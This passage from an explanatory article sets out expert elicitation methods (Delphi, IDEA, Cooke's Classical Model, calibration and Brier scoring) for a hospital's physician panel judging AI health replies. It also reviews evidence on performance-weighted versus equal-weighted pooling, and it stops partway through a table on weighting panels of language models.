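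The exercise with three melanoma specialists used Delphi, a method in which experts revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary but don't discuss the question with each other. Some versions continue until the experts agree, and researchers have required anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The melanoma exercise followed the European Food Safety Authority's version, which stops after a fixed number of rounds.

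IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts answer privately, look at each other's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator and then answer privately again. The organisers average the second answers. The planners of a bronchiolitis trial used IDEA to estimate how many infants would need hospital admission under each of two treatments, which helped them decide how many to recruit.

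The UK Medical Research Council (MRC) funded a reference protocol for health care. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, set out its steps:

1. Choose simple quantities that experts can observe, such as the proportion of patients who recover, and test the questions on a few people.
2. Recruit at least five experts with a range of views, and train them to express uncertainty.
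3. Take each expert's estimates individually, face to face where possible, and record the reasons.
4. Show the experts their answers as a graph and let them revise.
5. Average the results with equal weights.

An expert can state a probability distribution by placing chips in bins. Someone who puts 10 of 20 chips in the bin for 20% to 30% gives that range a probability of one half. Cooke's protocol takes individual answers and weights experts by their scores on seed questions.

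Soares and colleagues found advantages and drawbacks in each design. Discussion in SHELF can help where evidence is limited, because experts learn from each other, but it needs an experienced facilitator and everyone has to be available at the same time. Consensus can also make a divided panel look more certain than it is. Delphi limits group pressure, but repeated rounds are impractical when time is short or experts are few. The task force suggests the MRC protocol for urgent decisions and warns that smaller budgets may not cover consensus methods. It gives no hours or prices for any protocol and found little or no evidence on which methods work best.

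In experiments by Bojke and colleagues using simulated medical data, people who revised their estimates after seeing a group summary were no more accurate than people who didn't. This casts some doubt on Delphi but isn't decisive, because those who revised may have started out less accurate.

Few organisations do this in practice. Forsyth (2025) reviewed 35 recent cancer appraisals by NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, and found that only four used structured elicitation to estimate long-term survival. Despite the resources the elicitation required, analysts mostly used the experts' numbers as a rough check on their models.

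### Which steps work for hundreds of replies

A dry run exposes ambiguous wording before it affects the whole budget. The hospital could have all six physicians judge the same ten replies, which would use 60 of its 720 judgments. If they disagree about whether a reply must mention that it came from an AI, the organiser can rewrite the criterion before they make the other 660 judgments.

Training in probability guards against confusing variation between patients with uncertainty about the average. A physician who is asked for the average length of a hospital stay may give a wide range because patients differ, even if they know the average well. Physicians who only mark criteria don't need this training, but they do need examples of replies that just pass and just fail, and the dry run will supply some. Bojke and colleagues found only weak evidence that training reduces bias, and the psychiatrists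 who scored mental health replies still disagreed widely after a 90-minute session.

Private answers protect against anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first figure they hear, and against deference to a senior colleague. They add no work with hundreds of replies, because the software can hide other physicians' marks. In elicitation protocols, experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate so that they don't fix on one number too early, but this step has no use for yes-or-no marks.

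Recorded reasons help the organiser distinguish a misreading from a real difference of opinion. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, 720 reasons would use six of the 60 hours. Asking for one only when a physician marks a criterion as not met would take about 83 minutes at HealthBench's failure rate of 23%.

Group discussion and repeated rounds take too much time to use on many replies. With six physicians and five minutes per judgment, two rounds of Delphi would take an hour of physician time per reply, so the hospital could cover 60 replies. IDEA with a ten-minute discussion would take two hours per reply and cover 30. The chips and bins are also too slow for individual replies and are better suited to the few numbers that affect the whole project, such as how many patients will act on a reply without seeing a doctor.

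Discussion makes more sense for the rubric, because physicians will apply the result many times. A private vote is a quick way to find the criteria that need discussion. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted privately to keep or delete each criterion and suggested changes, and the organisers discarded any criterion with fewer than two votes to keep it. The hospital could vote the same way and meet only about the disputed criteria. Discussing a criterion for ten minutes with all six physicians uses an hour of the budget, but if the criterion then applies to 300 replies, that is 12 seconds per reply.

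## Scoring specialists on questions with known answers

Once the hospital has settled on its questions, it has to decide how far to trust each of its six physicians. Reputation is a poor guide. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) cites a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications but not the quality of each expert's judgments.

The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. The experts also answer the questions of interest, and the organiser weights those answers by each expert's score on the seeds. Cooke designed the model for uncertain quantities, such as how many patients in a group will return to hospital. It is much harder to apply to the yes-or-no marks that make up most of the work of checking AI replies.

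### From stated ranges to a calibration score

Suppose a physician answers a seed question about how many of the last 100 patients discharged after heart failure came back within 30 days. She gives 10, 20 and 35 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This means she sees a 5% chance that the number is 10 or lower, a 50% chance that it is above 20, and a 5% chance that it is above 35. These values divide the scale into four intervals with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

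The organiser looks up the true value for each of the $M$ seeds and counts how many fell in each of her intervals. Dividing the counts by $M$ gives the observed shares $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. If her probabilities are right, $s$ should be close to $p$, apart from luck. The model measures the gap by

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l},$$

where an empty interval adds nothing. The gap is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the true values fall into the intervals independently and with the stated probabilities, $2M \cdot I(s,p)$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such gaps become by chance. The calibration score is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed:

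$$\mathrm{Cal} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2M \cdot I(s,p)\right)$$

Statisticians call this a p-value. A score near zero means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the physician's misses.

Suppose a specialist answers ten seeds, and one true value falls below her 5th percentile, four fall in each middle interval and one falls above her 95th. Each outer interval contributes $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069$ and each middle one $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.45) = -0.047$. The sum is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so she scores 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect match would need half a seed in each outer interval.

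| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | $2M \cdot I(s,p)$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 13.86 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The physician in the last row is badly overconfident, since six of ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports a score of around 0.01 for this case, but its formula gives 0.0018. The physician in the row above had only one value outside her ranges, as expected for 90% ranges. She scores almost as badly because she consistently guessed too low, with every true value above her median.

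Moderate overconfidence has a fairly small effect on the calibration score. Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert with accurate 90% ranges has only a 1% chance of missing four or more times in ten. Yet an expert with four misses, two below the range and two above, gets a calibration score of 0.10, because the test measures any departure from the four probabilities, not just too many misses.

### Why 0.83 is not much better than 0.39

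Hanea and Nane constructed the example in the top two rows of the table. Two experts give identical 90% ranges for all ten seeds and identical medians for six of them. On the other four, one expert's median is exactly the true value. That expert gets the lower score, 0.39, because the model counts a true value equal to the median as below it, which puts seven of the ten values below the median and three above. Exact hits are rare, but any two true values that land just on the other side of the median have the same effect.

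Luck alone can easily produce a difference of this size. A physician whose probabilities are exactly right has a 38% chance of scoring 0.39 or less on ten independent seeds. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few seeds. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against fine comparisons and treat any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good. But if two physicians' ranges are equally informative, the model still gives the one who scores 0.83 more than twice the weight of the one who scores 0.39.

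Very low scores are much better evidence, and they are common. Colson and Cooke looked at about 320 experts in 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on Cooke's method, the best and worst scores in a panel usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

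Specialists may know a great deal about their subject and still state ranges that are too narrow. Bojke and colleagues point out that organisers in health care usually recruit experts for their subject knowledge, not their quantitative background. Practice questions with feedback should come before the seed questions, so that a low score doesn't just reflect confusion about what a 5th percentile is.

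Seeds are less reliable at catching milder faults. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated experts whose 90% ranges were 65% of the correct width. About a third of these experts scored above 0.05 even with 30 independent seeds. Ten seeds can identify a wildly overconfident physician but can't rank six reasonably good ones.

### Information, weights and the pooled answer

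A physician could protect her calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be no use to anyone. The model therefore also scores information, which measures how concentrated her probabilities are compared with a flat background. To set the background for a seed question, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and all the experts' percentiles, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. For percentages, the background can simply run from 0 to 100. If $r_l$ is the share of the background that interval $l$ covers, her information score on one question is

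$$\mathrm{Inf} = \sum_{l=1}^{4} p_l \ln\frac{p_l}{r_l},$$

and her overall score is the average across the seeds.

On a background of 0 to 100, the answer 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. But 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, even though its 90% range is three times as wide, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel. If one colleague gives an enormous range, the background grows and everyone else's information score rises, so scores from different panels are not comparable.

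An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_e \propto \mathrm{Cal}_e \times \mathrm{Inf}_e \times \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Cal}_e \ge \alpha\}$$

The last term is 1 if the expert reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The table shows three physicians with no cut-off, assuming each gives the same kind of range on every seed.

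| Physician | Calibration | Typical 90% range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 0.39 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 0.002 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

B's narrower ranges make up for a lower calibration score, but C's are not nearly narrow enough to do so. This is typical, because information scores within a panel usually vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove C.

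The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest. With it, the score is strictly proper in the long run, so experts can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. Cooke's theory requires a cut-off but doesn't set its level. The software tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, builds the pooled answer, and scores the pool on the seeds as if it were another expert. It then keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information.

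This procedure can give most of the panel no weight. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts scored between roughly one in a billion and 0.45, and two of them received all the weight. In 15 of the 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight. A hospital that paid six physicians might therefore end up relying on one. Hanea and Nane argue that an expert with no weight can still be useful, since everyone's answers help set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert entirely lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

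For each question of interest, the pool is a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

$$F(x) = \sum_e w_e F_e(x)$$

Here $F_e(x)$ is the probability that expert $e$ gives to a value of $x$ or less, with the probability spread evenly inside each interval. Suppose A and B have equal weight and estimate how many of 100 patients will follow a piece of AI advice without calling a doctor. A answers 20, 40 and 60, and B answers 50, 60 and 70. The pool's percentiles are about 21, 53 and 70. Averaging the two physicians' percentiles would give 35, 50 and 65, a much narrower range that doesn't reflect how far apart their estimates are.

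In a variant called item weights, the organiser uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of the average. A cardiologist who is unsure about a skin condition can then reduce her own influence by giving a wide range. This helps only if she recognises when she is unsure.

The weighted pool usually looks better than a plain average on the seed questions used to set the weights, but that is weak evidence of how it will do on new questions.

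### Where medicine can find seeds

A good seed question makes a physician reason under uncertainty in the same way as the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of a city, are useless as seeds. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on such questions, and that experts' scores on them don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field.

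Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field whose outcomes will be known soon after the experts answer. The Great Lakes study used such predictions, including one of the year's commercial fish catch, which government agencies published later. Hanea and Nane treat known values from a neighbouring field as a last resort.

Medical panels have found seeds too. The studies in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* include 18 experts who answered 8 seeds on haemophilia, 8 who answered 10 on the repair of obstetric fistula, and 6 who answered 10 on future antimicrobial resistance in the UK. A hospital that is checking AI replies could draw on several kinds of record:

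| Source | Possible seed question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy results | Of the next 100 moles this clinic biopsies, how many will be melanoma? | Clinics biopsy only suspicious moles |
| Follow-up | Of 200 patients whose messages mentioned chest pain, how many went to an emergency department within a week? | Some went to another hospital |
| Unpublished registry data | What share of patients who started this drug last year stopped within three months? | A panel member may have seen the data |
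| A trial about to report | What share of the control group had a stroke within a year? | The results may leak or arrive late |

Biopsy results are not always definitive, because pathologists often contradict themselves on borderline slides. One pathologist's reading of such a slide therefore shouldn't decide another doctor's score. Organisers can leave out borderline slides or use only cases on which several pathologists independently agreed.

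A different weakness of outcomes is that one patient's recovery doesn't establish that the reply was safe. If 2% of patients with a certain symptom have a medical emergency, telling them all to wait at home may be bad advice even though 98 in 100 will be fine. Outcomes work better as seeds when the physician estimates how many patients in a group will come to harm.

Seeds should also take the same form as the questions that follow. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities vary together.

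Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are up to 35 questions of interest, based on experience, not controlled studies. If each of the hospital's six physicians answered 15 seeds at five minutes each, the seeds would take up 90 of the 720 judgments. Someone with medical knowledge also has to help write the seeds, and that person can't then take the test. A panel of six can hardly spare a member, so the hospital should ask a retired colleague or someone from another department to help.

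When the answers to the seed questions used for scoring already exist, a physician could look them up, so Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present for those questions, even if only by video. Mixing the seed questions in with the others also helps, since physicians are then equally tired when answering both.

### Seeds that share a cause

Suppose all ten seed questions are about admissions at different hospitals in one winter, and a severe flu season pushes every figure above what any sensible physician would have predicted. The calibration score counts this as ten separate errors, although the physician failed to foresee only the severity of the flu season. The chi-square calculation assumes that the seeds are independent, and organisers can easily break that assumption by taking them all from the same set of records.

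Calleo measured how much related seeds distort scores by simulating experts whose probabilities were exactly right. With independent seeds, about 5% of these experts should score below 0.05. With strongly related seeds, 14% did so when there were 10 seeds, 39% when there were 30, and 68% when there were 100. Adding related seeds makes the problem worse because the test counts each one as independent evidence. The 68% is an extreme case, since few panels answer close to 100 seeds, but even 14% is nearly three times the intended rate.

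Calleo's correction replaces the number of seeds with an effective number,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{\delta},$$

where the design effect $\delta$ is 1 for independent seeds and larger for related ones. Suppose the ten seeds of the badly overconfident physician were worth only six independent ones. The statistic would fall from 15.0 to 9.0, and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03. She would still look overconfident, but the evidence against her would be much weaker.

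Calleo also analysed three published studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth. Each asked about similar quantities in several regions and periods. Their 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions give about 8 to 15. The data can't show which assumptions are right because every expert in a panel faces the same true values, so a true value that surprised all of them looks the same as a bias they all share.

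Adding more seeds of the same kind also helps only up to a point. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent seeds.

The correction gives a fairer account of each expert, but it didn't improve the pooled answers in Calleo's simulations. Pools with corrected weights performed about the same as ordinary pools or slightly worse, probably because uncorrected scoring still penalized the truly poor experts most. The hospital would gain more from choosing varied seeds. Ten questions about different conditions, departments and seasons should be far more informative than ten about one winter.

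### Scoring yes-or-no judgments

A physician can't give three percentiles for whether a reply meets the clinical standard. She can give a probability, and Cooke proposed a version of the calibration score for this. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe how it works with ten bins. Replies to which the physician gives a probability between 0% and 10% go into a bin that counts as 5%, those between 10% and 20% into one that counts as 15%, and so on. If bin $i$ holds $n_i$ replies and a share $s_i$ of them turn out to meet the standard, the statistic is

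$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} 2n_i\left[s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i} + (1-s_i)\ln\frac{1-s_i}{1-p_i}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the bin's nominal probability. The organiser compares it with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

This takes far more seeds, because each yes-or-no answer gives little information about a probability. A rule of thumb requires both $n_i p_i$ and $n_i(1-p_i)$ to be at least 4. The 5% bin therefore needs 80 replies. All ten bins together need at least 288, even if the replies are spread across them in exactly the right numbers, but each of the hospital's physicians can make only 120 judgments.

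Hanea and Nane tried a shortcut that compares how many events occurred with how many the expert's probabilities implied. This measure has an exact distribution, so it doesn't depend on a large sample, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a physician gives a 95% chance of passing to ten replies that all fail and a 5% chance to ten that all pass. Her probabilities imply ten passes and ten occur, so she gets a perfect score of 1 even though she was wrong about every reply. Hanea and Nane found erratic results when they applied the measure to forecasts of political events, and they say it needs more work.

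Good calibration on yes-or-no judgments also doesn't require an expert to tell good replies from bad ones. In HealthBench, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a physician who gave every criterion a 77% chance of being met would be almost perfectly calibrated while rating good and bad replies the same.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. If $q_j$ is the physician's probability that reply $j$ meets the standard, and $y_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

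$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(q_j-y_j)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose eight of ten replies meet the standard. A physician who gives every reply an 80% chance of meeting it scores 0.16. A colleague who gives 90% to each of the eight good replies and 30% to each of the two bad ones scores 0.026.

The logarithmic score is harsher on confident mistakes:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[y_j \ln q_j + (1-y_j)\ln(1-q_j)\right]$$

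| Probability given to what turned out to be true | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Both scores are strictly proper, so a physician who believes that a reply has a 70% chance of meeting the standard minimises her expected penalty by saying 70%. With an infinite penalty, however, one wrong answer of "100%" would permanently ruin a physician's average. The Brier score is therefore safer for a small panel, unless the organiser limits answers to between 1% and 99%.

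Cooke objects to the Brier score because its average has no known distribution, so the organiser can't easily tell skill from luck. This is less of a problem now that a computer can redraw the test items at random thousands of times and count how often one physician would still beat another.

Accuracy on hidden test items is simpler and needs no probabilities. The organiser mixes replies with known verdicts into the ordinary work and counts the share that each physician marks correctly:

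$$A = \frac{\text{number of correct marks}}{M}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{M}}$$

For a physician who gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 10 items and 11 points with 50. Distinguishing that physician from one who gets 90% right would take about 200 items each at the usual statistical standards. Hidden items can reveal a physician who is careless or has misunderstood the criterion, but they are a poor basis for giving physicians' judgments slightly different weights.

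Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 77% of test replies meet the standard, a physician who passes everything is 77% accurate and catches no dangerous replies. The organiser should therefore calculate two rates:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{bad replies failed}}{\text{all bad replies}}, \qquad \text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{good replies passed}}{\text{all good replies}}$$

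At a failure rate of 23%, 50 test items would include only 11 or 12 bad replies, too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. The hospital can add more by changing one fact in each of several sound replies, such as multiplying a dose by ten, which also makes the reference answer certain. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes naturally, so a good catch rate on them doesn't guarantee a good catch rate on natural errors.

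### Judgments with no reference answer

These scores can't show whether a reply was too blunt, too cautious or too quick to recommend a doctor. When two psychiatrists disagreed over whether a mental health reply must state that it came from an AI, no test or follow-up study could have shown which was right. Norms of tone and caution don't meet the ideal cited by Colson and Cooke, which is that experts judge quantities someone could measure in principle, even if nobody can in practice.

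If an organiser uses the panel's majority view as the reference answer, the score measures how closely each physician agrees with colleagues. Suppose five of the six physicians pass replies that fail to mention a rare but serious side effect. The one who objects gets the lowest score and loses influence over the question where a warning is most valuable.

A hospital can adopt a written rule, such as requiring every reply about chest pain to say when to call an ambulance. The organiser can then check whether physicians apply the rule correctly. A high score shows that a physician follows the rule, but not that the rule is right.

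Some disputes about norms contain a factual claim that the hospital can test. A physician who wants stronger warnings may believe that patients ignore mild ones. The hospital can ask all six physicians how many of 100 patients would seek urgent care after reading each version, then run a small trial and score their estimates. If the stronger warning sends many more healthy people to hospital for each emergency it catches, the physicians may still disagree about whether that is worth it. The hospital has no grounds for giving the better forecaster a larger vote on that question.

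## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights require physicians to answer seed questions, which equal weights don't need. Early results suggested that this was a good use of their time. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reviews comparisons by Cooke and a colleague in which the performance-weighted pool beat the equal-weight pool in 44 of 45 studies. But these comparisons scored both pools with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. An expert who was lucky on those questions received a large weight, and the same luck then raised the weighted pool's score.

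The important test of the weights is how well they do on new questions. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because the true answers to those questions seldom become known. They therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and test the pooled judgments on the rest.

### Holding back a fifth of the seeds

A large test of this kind covers 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions in total. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of the experts would fail a calibration test at the 5% level. Some may have failed only because the true answers to their seed questions shared a cause.

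Ten seeds allow 45 ways of choosing eight to set the weights. For each choice, the researchers scored both pools on the other two seeds, then averaged the scores. The performance-weighted pool had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about twice in ten million times. The performance-weighted pool's score was typically 1.63 times the equal-weighted pool's (geometric mean across studies).

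The equal-weight pool was slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for the weighted pool, so the 63% figure doesn't mean that the weighted answers were 63% more accurate. The drawback of equal weights was that they gave wider ranges. When several experts give narrow ranges that disagree, their average is a wide range, which often contains the truth but may be too vague to guide a decision. Performance weights remove much of the panel and keep the range narrow. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that in 33 of these studies the weighted pool had about twice the information score of the equal-weight pool, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide.

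The gain depended mostly on the best expert in the panel. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where that person received all the weight and 1.4 in the others. It was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score exceeded 0.5 and 1.2 elsewhere. An organiser can't know beforehand whether a panel includes such a person. Colson and Cooke found no clear link between the gain and the number of experts or seed questions.

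For a single best estimate, asking experts for ranges improves accuracy more than weighting the experts does. Cooke and colleagues found that the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool's median. Performance weights therefore reduced the equal-weight pool's error by only about 12%, and this comparison used the same seed questions that set the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, but the medians of both pools were close to the correct answer of 200.

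### How much the split can show

If an organiser uses only a few seeds to set the weights, the weights mostly reflect luck. If only a few are left for the test, the test scores do. Colson and Cooke tried different splits on their 33 studies:

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Typical score ratio | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 19 of 33 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 of 33 |
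| 80% | 1.44 | 26 of 33 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 of 33 |

They prefer 80% because the weights are then fairly stable and resemble those a study would use. The ratio was 3.36 on the seeds used to set the weights, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on held-out seeds.

A two-question test is also crude. If both true values fall within the pool's 90% ranges, one above its median and the other below, the calibration score is 0.94. If both are within the ranges but on the same side of the median, the score drops to 0.36, yet a perfectly calibrated pool would get this result about 40% of the time. Averaging over 45 pairs helps, but the pairs aren't independent because they all come from the same ten questions.

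The weights themselves can also vary widely. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seeds, and each test used 13 of them to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 possible tests. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which 13 seeds set the weights. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method but not the particular weights a study produces. Calleo found further signs of this sensitivity in 45 published studies. Reducing the effective number of seeds by 20% to 50%, to allow for shared causes, shifted more than 5% of the weight in 29% to 44% of the studies.

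Performance weights can beat equal weights on the original seed questions and still do worse on new ones. In a study labelled San Diego, with eight experts and ten seeds, the performance-weighted pool scored higher than the equal-weight pool on the original seeds but less than half as much on held-out seeds.

### Shuffling answers among the experts

Cooke and colleagues also tested the idea that experts in the same panel differ only by luck, which they call the random expert hypothesis. If that is true, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. For each seed, the researchers dealt the panel's answers at random to imaginary experts. They then scored them like real experts, and repeated the process 1,000 times per study.

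Suppose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one physician's four intervals, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across a colleague's. Their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.002, which average 0.42. After a shuffle, each imaginary physician might have 2, 3, 3 and 2, which scores 0.10. The real average is much higher because one physician made most of the misses.

In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers still estimate that about a fifth of panels have no real differences between experts. Very low scores were harder to explain by chance than very high ones, so the evidence supports using scores to spot poor experts more strongly than using them to pick the best.

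The shuffle can't distinguish lasting skill from a bad day. A physician who was tired throughout the session, or misunderstood what a 5th percentile is, would do badly on most of the seed questions, and the test would count this as a real difference. That may not matter if she answers the questions of interest in the same session, but it would matter if she went on judging replies for weeks.

Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also means rejecting the idea that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten seed questions measure that skill too poorly for performance weights to improve on equal weights.

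The question may also matter more than the expert who answers it. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true values fell within each expert's distribution in the ice sheet study. The questions explained 55.3% of the variation and the experts 1.75%, similar to the 2.4% physician share in HealthBench. This analysis measures whether experts tend to guess too high or too low, so it would miss an overconfident expert whose errors went both ways. On two of the 16 questions, the true value lay on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' distributions. No weighting scheme can do much to correct the pool when all the experts guess too low.

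### The critics and Cooke's replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights on the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well 21% of the time.

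Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same test to 40 studies. The weighted pool's advantage was smaller and no longer clear, and they questioned whether seed questions were worth the effort. Both pools did better than the best single expert, which is a concern for a method that often gives one expert all the weight.

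Cooke (2008) objected in *Response to discussants* that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Removing a seed raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, so they have more influence on the prediction for that seed. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is correctly 50%. If the test removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 32%.

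The coin example is a weaker defence than it seems. Nine tosses can't split evenly, so weights based on them will always favour one expert and predict the next toss of a fair coin worse than equal weights would. The test exaggerates the loss in a perfectly balanced sequence, but it correctly shows that equal weights are better there. Colson and Cooke's stronger objection is that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those of the standard software.

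Cooke also ran his own test on 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. He set the weights on one half of the seeds and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, a result he gives about one chance in 800 if the methods were equal. But each study supplies two comparisons, so the 26 aren't independent. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two, which still favours them, though less decisively.

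On the effort required, Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work in a typical study goes into writing clear questions, which the organiser should do anyway. They accept that measuring performance takes time and that analysts who can run the method are hard to find.

Ecologists who tried the method also found it demanding. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used forecasts that 58 people in eight groups had made on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Although the reef is heavily monitored, the researchers struggled to find questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months. For the typical group, performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights but no better calibration score. The researchers tested this only on the seed questions that had set the weights, so the gain on new questions may be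 smaller. They conclude that whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the decision.

The evidence from forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States is no clearer. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared performance weights with equal weights for panels of people and of computer models, using two ways of filling in missing forecasts. Performance weights helped the computer models and hurt the human panel under one method, but did the reverse under the other.

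### Weighting compared with discussion

An organiser can also let the experts decide among themselves whose judgment to trust. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares this approach with Cooke's method in planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seeds alone and then discussed the same seeds under SHELF, a protocol in which a group agrees on one distribution. For Cooke's method, the researchers predicted each seed using weights based on the other nine.

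| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Cooke's method gave the best point estimates, and SHELF did better on the two scores for the whole distribution. With only three people and ten questions, none of these differences is reliable. The squared-error comparison is especially unreliable because the questions used different scales, so one question with large numbers could determine the ranking.

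For the estimates about the trial, Cooke's method gave two specialists weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and the third no weight, but most of the results were similar to those from the equal-weight pool. SHELF gave narrower ranges, which may be because the specialists learned from each other or because they became overconfident after agreeing.

### Panels of language models

Performance weights are much easier to test on language models, which can answer thousands of seed questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had models give a probability for each option in two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. Each model's weight in a subject was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a confident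 mistake reduced the weight sharply.

This borrows Cooke's idea but not his formula. A model with a geometric mean of 60% gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with 40%, while Cooke's calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly:

| Panel and test | Equal averaging | Performance weights | Best single model |
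|---|---|---|---|
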